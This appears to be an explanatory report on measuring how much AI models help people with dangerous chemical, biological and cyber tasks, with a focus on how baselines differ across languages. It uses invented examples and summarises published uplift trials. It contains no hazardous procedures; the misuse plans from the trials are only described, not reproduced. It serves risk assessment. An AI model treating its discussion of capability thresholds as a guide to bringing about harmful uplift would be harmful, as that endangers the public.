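# Measuring AI uplift when technical knowledge is unevenly spread across languages

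## Uplift, the no-AI baseline and the problem of language

Uplift is the extra capability a person gains from an artificial intelligence (AI) model, compared with what they could do without it. Developers and governments use the term in risk assessment, when they ask whether a model would help someone without expertise mount a cyberattack or build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Most published work assumes a person who reads English and searches an English-language internet, but most people in the world do not read English. This raises the questions of how to measure uplift for them and whether they gain more or less from a model than English readers do.

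### What uplift measures

Uplift is the change that access to an AI model causes in a person's chance of completing a task or in the quality of the result. Measuring it requires comparing how people do with the model and without it. The result without the model is the no-AI baseline, meaning what the same person could achieve with the resources they would otherwise have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes uplift studies as comparisons against "a relevant baseline such as merely having internet access". Treaties and national security laws limit which tasks researchers may test, so studies often use harmless substitutes such as growing low-risk bacteria or synthesising a pharmaceutical.

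A model's answers are a poor guide to risk by themselves, because much of the same information is already in textbooks, journals and web pages. A model that recites a standard laboratory procedure gives a good deal of help to someone without a textbook but almost none to someone who has one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a finding that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, but its experts still see substantial uncertainty about what such scores mean for risk. Some specialists think the difficulty of getting equipment and materials and carrying out complex procedures would stop most novices anyway. A developer deciding whether to release a model, or how heavily to guard it, needs to know what difference the model makes. OpenAI therefore builds its biological and chemical threat models around "meaningful counterfactual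 uplift" (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026), where "counterfactual" means measured against what would have happened without the model.

Test scores are still useful, partly because they are far cheaper to collect than results from trials with people. A model that fails simple questions about a technique is unlikely to teach it well, so a low score is fair evidence of low uplift. A high score is much weaker evidence of uplift because it doesn't show what the user could have found elsewhere.

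### Two students and one technique

Passaging is a routine job in cell culture. When cells crowd their flask, a technician loosens them from the surface with an enzyme, dilutes them and moves a portion into fresh flasks. Common beginner mistakes include leaving the enzyme on too long and letting bacteria in.

Suppose two biology students, equally able and equally well equipped, have a week to learn cell culture. Hannah reads English, while Sophea reads Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, and no English. Hannah has a textbook, free handbooks from companies that sell cells, hours of video, and years of forum threads where people work out why their cultures died. Sophea finds some lecture notes and one short video in Khmer, but nothing about what to do when the cells die. She can use a translation program to read an English page, but she has to find the page first, and it is hard to guess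 the English search terms for a problem she has never seen described.

In this invented example, Hannah has an 80% chance of passaging her cells successfully by the end of the week without a model, and Sophea has a 40% chance. With the same model, Hannah's chance rises to 90% and Sophea's to 75%. Hannah's uplift is 10 percentage points and Sophea's is 35, although Hannah is still more likely to succeed.

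An assessor who had only the English baseline would subtract Hannah's 80 from Sophea's 75 and conclude that the model had made Sophea slightly worse. A more likely mistake is to test only people like Hannah, find a gain of 10 points, and publish that as the model's uplift. That figure is correct for Hannah, but applying it to Sophea understates her gain by more than two thirds.

The remedy is a language-specific baseline, which researchers estimate for people who work without AI in one named language, given the access those people have to English and to translation. If Sophea's supervisor reads English and will explain a handbook to her, her chance of success without the model is higher than 40% and her uplift is smaller, even though nothing about Khmer has changed.

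### Little text, little literature, no English

Sophea faces three separate disadvantages: her language has little digital text, it has little technical literature, and she cannot read English. Discussions of AI and language often conflate these under the label "low-resource".

A low-resource language usually means one with little digital text. Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) report in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, a review from the AI company Cohere, that easily available data cover only around 1,500 of the world's 7,000 languages, and that a language's resources are out of proportion to its number of speakers. Bengali, for example, has more than 200 million native speakers, but *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a study built around a Korean and English benchmark for national-security risks, classes it as low-resource and Italian, with well under half as many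 speakers, as high-resource.

Each disadvantage affects a different part of the uplift calculation. Models learn from large amounts of text, so a shortage of digital text in a language mainly affects how well a model works in that language, and therefore the result with AI. A shortage of technical literature lowers the baseline because it limits what a person can look up without AI. The ability to read English determines whether a person depends on that local literature.

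In Nigeria, a shortage of technical text in a person's first language does not always limit what they can read. Yoruba has tens of millions of speakers but little digital text, and its technical literature is scarce. When researchers asked a small open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) for song lyrics, it reproduced them in English but not in Yoruba. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) explains that the model could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics at all. But English is Nigeria's official language and the language of its universities, so a Yoruba speaker who has studied biology has almost certainly studied it in English. That person's baseline is much closer to Hannah's than to Sophea's. They can also question the model in English, so its weak Yoruba hardly limits them. A Yoruba speaker who left school at twelve may be in Sophea's position, or a worse one.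 Because speakers of the same language differ in whether they can read English, a baseline has to describe a particular group of people.

Japan is nearly the opposite case. Many Japanese adults read English with difficulty, but this limits them less than Sophea's lack of English limits her, because digital text, textbooks and technical journals are abundant in Japanese. Some speakers of small languages can also use technical literature in a language other than English. Many Kyrgyz speakers who know no English read Russian, which has a very large technical literature, so a researcher who estimated their baseline by searching the web in Kyrgyz would set it far too low.

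### More to gain, or less help

Two expectations about people like Sophea point in opposite directions.

One view is that people with less literature in their language have more to gain from AI. They have more room to improve, since a person with an 80% chance of success can gain at most 20 percentage points, while a person with a 40% chance can gain up to 60. A model trained on a large amount of English text can also find relevant material, translate it and explain it in another language. Hannah already has good substitutes for this help.

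The other expectation is that the model will be worse in Sophea's language. Peppin and colleagues found that models still underperform outside English despite a concerted research effort. Even in Korean, a widely spoken language, answers in *ROK-FORTRESS* were on average half as long as in English. This was true of Korean models as well as global ones, though a shorter answer is not necessarily less useful. If poor Khmer answers lifted Sophea only from 40% to 45%, her uplift would be 5 points, half of Hannah's. She would also find it harder to catch the model's mistakes, because she may have nothing like the handbook Hannah can use to check a doubtful incubation time.

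The two expectations partly share a cause, since a language in which people have published little gives readers less to consult and models less to learn from. Which expectation holds depends on whether the baseline falls further than the model's performance, and we can only find that out by measuring both. The answer will also vary by model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which failed at Yoruba lyrics, dates from 2024 and was small even then. *ROK-FORTRESS* includes a rerun of an older safety test on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026, in ten languages. The difference in unsafe answers between high-resource and low-resource languages had shrunk to within one percentage point for every frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. That result is encouraging about safeguards, but it doesn't show how much an answer in Bengali would help a Bengali reader.

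### The Frontier Model Forum's brief

The Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of leading AI developers, acknowledged the problem in an issue brief published on 7 July 2026, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*. According to the brief, most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 languages, and evaluations of CBRN and advanced cyber capabilities are "especially concentrated in English".

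The Forum gives several reasons to worry about this. People with harmful aims do not work only in English, and a model may behave differently in other languages. Technical knowledge is also spread across non-English resources, literature and communities, so English-only assessments "may understate what a model can surface". Unlike the argument about Sophea, this one concerns knowledge that English readers lack. A model that has learned from Japanese or Russian engineering texts could pass their contents on to Hannah, who could not have read them herself. The uneven spread of knowledge might therefore raise uplift for English readers as well. The Forum offers no example and no estimate of how often this happens.

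The Frontier Model Forum says that evaluations of CBRN and cyber capabilities should measure user uplift "rather than just model policy compliance", meaning whether the model refuses what its developer's rules forbid. It wants evaluations based on studies with human participants instead of fixed question sets, and baselines that capture the resources, expertise, time and tooling a user would have without the model. Language-specific baselines come first in its list of future work, which calls for "target-language web-search and reference baselines". A web-search baseline would presumably record what people can do with a search engine in their own language, and a reference baseline what they can do with textbooks and manuals in that language. The Forum does not define either baseline or explain how to build one.

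The Forum says more about the obstacles. Test material in other languages is scarce, hard to obtain or not annotated by experts. Translating an English test introduces unnatural phrasing and changes its meaning. Writing and grading a proper test requires native fluency and expertise in the risk domain, and few people have both. The Forum suggests sorting languages into priority tiers, and wants developers to disclose the baseline they used along with their results. This is good evidence that developers know about the gap, but it does not show how large the gap is.

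### Publications since July 2026

By September, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed one later issue brief, on AI agents and biological tools. The obvious places to look for uplift results broken down by language are the system cards that developers publish with new models to describe their tests and safeguards.

The biology tests in OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra have human baselines, but these don't measure uplift. One test, TroubleshootingBench, has 156 questions about errors in laboratory procedures that are not available online. Twelve experts with doctorates answered them, and OpenAI set its threshold at the 80th-percentile expert score, 36.4%. The model scored 48.4%, a result OpenAI does not break down by language. The test compares the model with specialists, whereas measuring uplift means comparing how a user performs with the model and how the same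 user performs without it. An expert's score does not show what Hannah or Sophea could do alone.

The next card, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), followed on 17 November and groups its biology evaluations by level of capability. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) picks out new tests in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, devises methods in computational biology, and runs a simulated laboratory. All measure what the model can do by itself, and none compares languages.

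The *International AI Safety Report 2026* came out in February, five months before the Forum's brief. Its section on biological and chemical risks lists evidence gaps, none of which concerns language: studies of real uplift are rare, chemical risks have had less attention than biological ones, developers report in varying detail, tests cover one tool at a time, and experts dispute whether AI mainly helps novices or people who already have skills. The Frontier Model Forum credits the same report with flagging multilingual safety as an underdeveloped field, but research under that name has mostly examined whether safeguards hold. For example, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which government testers from several countries judged whether models' answers were acceptable and how well the models refused, but nobody attempted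 a task with and without the model.

Work on CBRN uplift has moved towards stating the baseline openly. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) criticise existing evaluations for using different baselines and definitions of a non-expert, and they call for explicit baselines and criteria fixed in advance. They ask how much a model adds for a non-expert "relative to public tools alone". Hannah and Sophea do not have the same public tools, so this baseline must specify a language before it can be applied to both. The research organisation GovAI likewise finds, in *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, that biological risk evaluations are hard to compare across developers because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

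Claims of broad language coverage can mislead. Developers often write that they have evaluated a model "across N languages", and *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) warns that readers will assume these tests were nearly as rigorous as the English ones. It recommends providing evidence that outsiders can check for each language separately. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that multilingual evaluation must include users and real-world effects, because a model's scores alone cannot show how it behaves in use.

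## Choosing the comparison: which user, which resources, which scale

Organisations that measure uplift define it differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK AI Safety Institute ties uplift studies to harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used the word for the improvement of one model version over another. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) calls uplift "not well defined" and finds it clearer once researchers describe a particular person with particular motives and resources. A comparison between languages needs two such descriptions, one for each language. If they differ by accident, the uplift figures will differ for reasons unrelated to language.

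The *Principles and Guidelines* recommend stating each finding in one sentence that names the population and task, the AI access, the size of the effect, the outcome, the comparison and the period. For Sophea, the invented student who reads only Khmer, the sentence might read: "Among biology students who read Khmer but not English, a week's access to the model raised the share who passaged cells successfully from 40% to 75%, compared with web search, video and a translation program." Changing almost any part of that sentence would change the numbers, so researchers should settle the wording before they collect data. Otherwise, they could pick whichever version gave the result they hoped for.

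### The user

Many Khmer speakers read English better than Sophea but less well than Hannah, the English reader. They may understand an English product label but not a forum thread about dying cells. Researchers need to set an English reading level, and preferably test it with a short passage on the proxy topic, the harmless subject that stands in for a hazardous one. Asking people about their English is easier. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (2026), an experiment with an AI translation tool, participants listed the languages they spoke but took no standardised test.

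Developers describe their users mainly by training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes people with an undergraduate science degree for one risk threshold and, for a more severe one, a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. Gupta and colleagues set a minimum and maximum level of training for each field. Their biology participants must have completed at least one relevant college-level course but not a degree in the subject.

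None of these definitions mentions a language, and they do not carry over easily from one country to another. Gupta and colleagues count Advanced Placement classes towards their floor, but these are American secondary-school courses, so a team in Cambodia would have to find an equivalent. Where universities teach science partly in English, requiring a science degree would exclude most people like Sophea. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, acknowledges that uplift could depend on many user characteristics that researchers do not yet understand. Specialists consulted for the standard said it helps to record participants' education, background in the field, experience with AI and cognitive traits, a list that should also include reading language.

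Money can remove most of the language barrier, and more time also helps. Anthropic's well-funded team could hire a bilingual graduate, which would bring its baseline close to that of an English-reading team. With three months instead of a week, Sophea could find and translate much of what Hannah reads. So a separate baseline for each language matters most for individuals with little money and a short deadline.

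Researchers must also decide how alike the two groups should be. Hannah and Sophea are equally able and equally well equipped, so any difference in their uplift comes from language. Real English and Khmer readers also differ in schooling, income and laboratory experience. Matching participants on all of these isolates the effect of language. Recruiting typical members of each population shows how much the model helps each population, but not how much of the difference is due to language. Typical populations are usually more relevant to a risk assessment, while matched groups would be more useful to someone deciding whether to pay for better translation.

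### The resources allowed without AI

Researchers agree that the no-AI baseline should include search engines, libraries, textbooks and video, but a list of resources drawn up for English readers can leave out what others depend on. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which novices worked on five laboratory tasks without technical instruction from staff. Its table of permitted internet resources doesn't list translation tools, and all participants had to read English well enough to follow written protocols. OpenAI's baseline of "unlimited access" to older tools has a similar gap, since Hannah and Sophea have the same access to an English handbook that only Hannah can read.

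Help from other people is harder to deal with. If a trial permits it, the comparison is no longer controlled, because one participant may have a biologist in the family and another may know nobody who can help. But an English-reading friend may be Sophea's main route to the literature, so banning help would lower her baseline and probably inflate her measured uplift. One compromise is to give everyone in the Khmer group the same number of hours with a human translator who knows no biology.

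#### Machine translation

One could reasonably take translation programs away from the baseline group, because they are AI themselves and some run on the same kind of language model as a chatbot. Translating a text is also no longer clearly separate from explaining it. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* compared translations designed for readability with those designed for fidelity to the source. A program that turns a dense handbook into easy Khmer does part of what a chatbot would do for Sophea. If she has that program in the baseline, the measured uplift leaves out that part of the chatbot's help.

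The case for keeping translation programs is that people already use them. They were free and popular before 2021, and Sophea would still have the translate button in her browser if a developer decided not to release a new model. A literal ban on AI would also have to cover search engines, which have long used machine learning to rank pages.

This choice matters because it affects only one of the two groups. Sophea's 40% chance of success assumed she had a translation program. Suppose her chance without one would be 25%. The chatbot can translate for her, so her chance with it is still 75%. Removing the program from the baseline raises her uplift from 35 points to 50, while Hannah's stays at 10. The extra 15 points come from translation, which Sophea could have had without the new model.

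The main estimate should therefore include machine translation, limited to a named program that translates faithfully and does not answer questions. A second estimate without machine translation would show how much the result depends on including it.

#### AI summaries in search results

Search engines now often place an AI-written answer above the list of links. A student in the no-AI group who searches for why her cells are floating and reads that answer has had help from a language model. A trial that allows this compares a chatbot with a more limited AI tool, which will probably shrink the measured uplift. The novice biology trial blocked these summaries, as did *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), which accepted that its no-AI group would then search differently from students in everyday life.

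The argument for leaving the summaries on is that everyday search now includes them. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) notes that Google added them to its default results without asking users to opt in. A study of what a new chatbot adds for Sophea today should therefore compare it with the search page she sees today. Blocking the summaries also removes only some of the AI content. People increasingly use AI to produce web content, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out, and a firewall that stops summaries will let that content through.

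Summaries also reach languages unevenly. Google made them standard in the United States before it began making them standard in the European Union in early 2025, so many English readers had them before most readers of German or French. The query's language can matter as well. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) used 500 queries in English and Chinese, and the researchers obtained AI overviews from Baidu, a Chinese search engine, for only 20 of the English versions. If summaries stay on, one group's "no-AI" baseline may contain much more AI than the other's. Blocking them in every group is better for comparing languages. A developer who also wants to know what a release adds to current tools can run an extra group with the summaries on.

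### The moving baseline

As AI tools become common, people can do more without the newest model. The *Principles and Guidelines* cite interviews with 16 practitioners who had run uplift trials. In those interviews, "shifting user baselines" came up as a recurring difficulty.

Some developers deal with this by freezing the baseline at a date. OpenAI measures help to novices against tools available in 2021, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* keeps that date. For AI research, however, the *Preparedness Framework* compares the model's effect with what OpenAI's researchers could do in 2024. In its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic imagines a world with "access only to the best AI models as of 2023", so its baseline already includes chatbots.

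Uplift can be measured against a frozen baseline, which gives the total effect of chatbots so far, or a moving one, which gives the effect of the latest release. Suppose Sophea has a 40% chance of success without a chatbot, 55% with the first free one, 65% with last year's model and 75% with the new one. Her uplift is 35 points against the frozen baseline of no chatbot and 10 points against last year's model. The 10-point figure is the right one for deciding whether to release the new model, because withholding it would leave her at 65%. But a developer who looked only at the latest step could approve a series of modest increases without noticing how large the total had become.

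OpenAI uses both ideas. Its framework says that another developer's release of a dangerous model without comparable safeguards could raise the baseline risk in the world. OpenAI might then relax its own requirements, but only if it judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also mixes baselines in one table. Its lowest tier for CBRN risks compares the model with "publicly available information or search engines" and gives no date, while the next tier specifies 2021. Because search engines now include AI, the undated baseline changes over time.

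Frozen baselines become harder to reproduce every year. Researchers cannot give participants the web of 2021, or make them forget what they have learned from chatbots since. Freezing also affects languages differently, because translation programs have improved since 2021. A 2021 baseline counts that improvement as uplift for Sophea but not for Hannah, who never needed translation. Researchers should therefore report the baseline date and the permitted tools for each language.

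### Difference and ratio

After choosing the users and resources, researchers still have to choose a scale. In another invented example, with a harder task and a language called L, AI raises the success rate from 10% to 20% among English readers and from 2% to 8% among L speakers.

The risk difference is the success rate with AI minus the rate without it. English readers gain 10 percentage points and L speakers gain 6. The risk ratio is the rate with AI divided by the rate without it. English readers become twice as likely to succeed and L speakers four times as likely. L speakers therefore gain less by difference but more by ratio.

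A little algebra shows what decides the comparison in points. Let L₁ and L₀ be the success rates of L speakers with and without AI, and E₁ and E₀ the same rates for English readers. Uplift in L minus uplift in English is

(L₁ − L₀) − (E₁ − E₀) = (L₁ − E₁) − (L₀ − E₀)

The right-hand side contains the same four numbers in a different order. It is the gap between the groups with AI, minus the gap without it. In the example this gives

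(8 − 20) − (2 − 10) = −12 + 8 = −4 points

Statisticians call this quantity an interaction effect. L speakers are 8 points behind without AI and 12 points behind with it, so their uplift is 4 points smaller. A group that starts behind gains more points than the other group only if AI narrows the gap. In the earlier example, AI narrowed the gap between Sophea and Hannah from 40 points to 15, so Sophea's uplift was 25 points larger.

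The same rearrangement works for ratios if we divide instead of subtracting. L speakers succeed at one fifth of the English readers' rate without AI and two fifths with it. AI has therefore narrowed the relative gap, even though it has widened the gap in percentage points.

If both groups gain and the group with the lower baseline gains at least as many points, it must also have the higher ratio, because its gain is divided by a smaller number. But it can also have the higher ratio while gaining fewer points. The claim that "L speakers gain more" is therefore weaker when it rests on the ratio alone.

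Ratios are also unstable when few people succeed without AI. If the true baseline in L were 1% instead of 2%, the difference would rise only from 6 points to 7, but the ratio would double from 4 to 8. With a baseline of zero, the ratio is undefined. Even specialists can misjudge the baseline. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* assumed at the planning stage that 18.8% of the internet-only group would complete the core sequence of tasks. Far fewer did, yet many more than expected succeeded at cell culture.

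The identity holds for average quality scores as well as for success rates, but a ratio makes sense only on a scale with a true zero. Gupta and colleagues had experts rate accuracy on an 11-point scale, where a 4 does not mean twice as accurate as a 2. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends measuring success at several points in a procedure instead of using one yes-or-no result. Most of its volunteers without AI completed the protocol, which left little room for the completion rate to rise.

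### Borrowing the English baseline

Using the English baseline for L speakers repeats the mistake of subtracting Hannah's 80% from Sophea's 75%. It gives an uplift of 8 − 10 = −2 points, when the true uplift is 6. The 8-point error equals the gap between the two baselines, so testing the model more carefully in L would not reduce it.

An assessor also can't carry the English uplift over to L, whether as an absolute gain or as a ratio. Adding the English gain of 10 points to L's baseline gives a predicted success rate of 12% with AI. Doubling the baseline, as happened in English, gives 4%. The actual rate is 8%.

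### From uplift per person to the number of capable people

Differences and ratios describe the effect on a typical member of a group, but a government may care more about how many people can do something dangerous. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) justified one of its thresholds by saying that the capability "could greatly increase the number of actors" able to cause serious damage.

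Multiplying the risk difference by the number of people who attempt the task gives an estimate of that number. Suppose 1,000 English readers and 3,000 L speakers attempt it, and AI raises the number who succeed from 100 to 200 among English readers and from 60 to 240 among L speakers. AI then adds 180 successes among L speakers and 100 among English readers, even though the success rate rose by 6 percentage points for L speakers and 10 for English readers. If only 500 L speakers attempted the task, AI would add 30 successes among them.

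An uplift trial cannot measure how many people attempt a task outside the trial, and the number of people who speak the language is a poor substitute, since most of them will never try. AI may also change how many people try. Exploratory analyses in the novice biology trial suggested that access to AI made it easier for participants to start tasks. If AI raised the number of L speakers who tried from 3,000 to 4,000, the number who succeeded would rise from 60 to 320. That is an increase of 260, compared with 180 if the number who tried stayed at 3,000.

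| Measure | Question it answers | English readers | L speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | How many more people in every hundred succeed because of AI? | 10 | 6 |
| Risk ratio | By what factor does AI multiply the success rate? | 2 | 4 |
| Success rate with AI | How likely is a person who has the model to succeed? | 20% | 8% |
| Additional successes, with 1,000 and 3,000 people attempting | How many more people succeed in total? | 100 | 180 |

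Readers can calculate any of these measures if researchers publish all four success rates, with and without AI in each language. Reporting only "fourfold uplift" would leave out that 92% of L speakers still failed with AI.

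## What published uplift trials used as their baseline

The success rates given so far for Hannah, Sophea and the L speakers are invented. Several teams have measured real ones by giving a model to some people but not to others and comparing the results. The group without the model is the control arm, and its success rate is the closest published figure to a no-AI baseline. The four trials described in most detail below report no results by language, so each baseline describes only the people the researchers recruited.

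### Early trials

Gupta and colleagues summarise two trials of biological planning that OpenAI and RAND published in 2024. OpenAI gave 100 people, half experts and half students, web access with or without GPT-4. It found at most a mild benefit, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. RAND compared 15 small teams and found no significant difference in the viability of their plans. In 2025 Anthropic reported uplift ratios of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, from groups of only 8 to 10 people. All these models are now old, and the results are mainly of historical interest.

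### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial comes from the research organisation Active Site, which published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* in February 2026. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked on five tasks. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, so they had to find a procedure themselves and pick the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The baseline group had only the internet, while the other group also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

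Only 4 of 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of 76 without it (6.6%) completed the sequence of three tasks that was the main outcome. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling. Because so few people finished, the researchers then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 (the matching upper limits are a coincidence). The researchers added this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one.

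Cell culture, the technique Hannah and Sophea were learning, gives a more informative comparison. Participants had to passage their cells three times and keep most of them alive. In total, 55.3% succeeded without AI and 68.8% with it, a difference of about 14 percentage points that was not quite statistically significant. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the rates were 62.5% without AI and 79.7% with it, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

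Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. As the weeks passed, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped them.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a much smaller pilot. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, attempted a routine procedure with harmless bacteria. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five in the internet-only control arm. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three, and a final test confirmed the product for three and two. With five people in each group, one person changes a group's success rate by 20 percentage points. Specialists helped participants in both groups who got stuck,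 so the control arm's baseline included expert help as well as the internet.

### Problems solved at a computer

A second trial published in February 2026 found a much larger effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems. The team came mainly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long coding or design task, with or without models. People in the control condition could search the web but had to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI summaries.

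Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as controls. They also report that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a gain of 12 percentage points and a risk ratio of only about 3.4. The figures probably differ because 4.16 is an odds ratio, as the label on its confidence interval (2.63 to 6.87) suggests. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and an odds ratio is always further from 1 than the corresponding ratio of success rates. The gain is large by any of these measures, although novices with AI still got most answers wrong.

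AI did not raise scores on one long design task, where participants averaged 53% with it and 58% without it, a difference that was not significant. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this changed the task from finding information to interpreting it. If they are right, much of the uplift on the other tasks came from help with finding information, which is also where Sophea is at her greatest disadvantage. Being given a paper in English would have helped her little. The evidence is thin because it comes from one task and about 15 people, and the instructions accidentally left out a required section.

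The models alone often did better than novices using them. On questions about molecular biology techniques, models alone scored 49%, while novices with AI scored 25%. A model's score can therefore overstate what its users achieve, whatever the language.

### Writing a plan and revising one

Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, published the largest of these trials in July 2026. Its 527 participants wrote hypothetical plans for misuse in one of the four CBRN domains. Experts rated the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

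The researchers excluded people with more training than the trial's maximum because such people might succeed without a model. Except in the nuclear domain, the researchers also excluded people with less than a minimum level of training, who could not act on a model's guidance. The baseline therefore describes people with some formal teaching in the subject and includes whatever they remember from class.

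Participants worked in three groups. One wrote a plan using an ordinary search engine, and another had the model from the start. The third wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with the model's help in a later session. This design separates help with building a plan from help with improving one. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if some rating rose in both comparisons by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of its scale.

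Only the radiological domain met that standard. In the chemical domain, the model helped people revise the practical side of their plans but not the science. In at least one domain, the results for building and revising were both significant but in opposite directions. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters, and in a repeat test it no longer exceeded the thresholds.

In the revising comparison, people had four more hours as well as the model, and nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time. Requiring a gain in both comparisons reduces this problem.

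The distinction between building and revising probably matters for language too. In cell culture, Hannah could draft a procedure from a handbook and ask a model to improve it. Sophea has very little to start from, so she would more likely ask for the whole procedure. A trial that tested only revising could miss most of her uplift.

Raters judged the model's teaching to be at expert level or better in 69% of the AI-assisted chemical plans they assessed, yet the chemical domain showed no material uplift. This may be because people with a search engine could find much of the same information. The same teaching might help someone more if they could not find that information by searching.

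### A later model and a different control arm

The Active Site and Scale AI trials used models from mid-2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial of a newer model. Novices took part in a written planning exercise, and graders checked their plans against 14 requirements. One group used a version of Reflection's own model, Beam. The comparison group used Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, rather than the internet alone.

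Reflection concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, but notes the small number of participants and one unusual result. A comparison between two models cannot establish this, because both might help a great deal. It can only measure what Beam adds for someone who already has Kimi K3, which is uplift against a moving baseline. That uplift could also vary by language. If Beam worked well in Khmer and Kimi K3 did not, Sophea would gain much more from Beam than Hannah would. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

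### Why the written and laboratory results disagree

AI more than tripled novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks but made no clear difference to the main outcome in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares the two results and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since the risk ratio of 3.4 for the computer-based tasks lies above both intervals from the Active Site laboratory trial.

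In a written task, participants can submit the model's answer as finished work. Those with AI wrote longer answers with more step-by-step lists, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that many contained text written by the model. In a laboratory, a person has to carry out the advice by hand, notice when something looks wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful help. Two fifths of Active Site's AI group never uploaded an image to a model. YouTube's popularity also makes sense, since handling a flask is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

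Lack of hands-on skill is only part of the explanation, though. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reexamined the transcripts and notebooks from the Active Site trial. In one task, participants chose pieces of DNA on a computer and then joined them. Active Site had recorded that 56 people in the AI group requested the right pieces. Many of them also requested others, and according to the notebooks, only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve succeeded, which is 41% of those 29 but only 21% of the 56.

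The models had often given bad advice, so some of the failures that looked like clumsy lab work began with a model's wrong answer. Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and that a new trial might find more uplift. Their recount covers only the AI group, so it doesn't show how often people without AI chose the wrong pieces.

The length of the tasks probably matters as well. The computer tasks lasted between an hour and a half and 13 hours, while the laboratory trial lasted eight weeks. In eight weeks, someone with a search engine can look up much of what a model would have told them on the first day. This would help explain why participants with AI succeeded at cell culture sooner but had only a modestly higher final success rate.

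These results give reason not to infer what people can do from what they can read. Active Site's internet group had textbooks, scientific databases, forums and video for eight weeks, yet 93% failed to complete the main sequence. A count of articles or web pages therefore can't be converted directly into a success rate.

However, more than half of the same group learned to culture cells without an instructor, which they could hardly have done with nothing to read or watch. A shortage of material should therefore lower the baseline most on tasks like cell culture, where novices can learn much of what they need by reading and watching.

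### Whose baseline the trials measured

| Trial | Where participants came from | English requirement | Results by language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site | Greater Boston, through universities, social media, recruitment platforms and community events | Enough to follow written technical and safety instructions | None |
| Scale AI and SecureBio | Not reported | Not reported | None |
| Amazon and Nemesys Insights | Academic contacts, student and faculty mailing lists, and social media; countries not reported | Not reported | None |
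| Los Alamos | Employees of the laboratory | Not reported | None |

Active Site published its participants' ages, ethnicity, education and perfectionism scores, but not their first languages. Boston has many international students, so some participants may well have learned English as a second language. It is unknown whether AI helped them more than it helped native speakers. Active Site found no clear sign that AI's effect on cell culture varied with reasoning ability, experience with biology, experience with AI or use of YouTube, although a trial of this size could have missed all but large differences.

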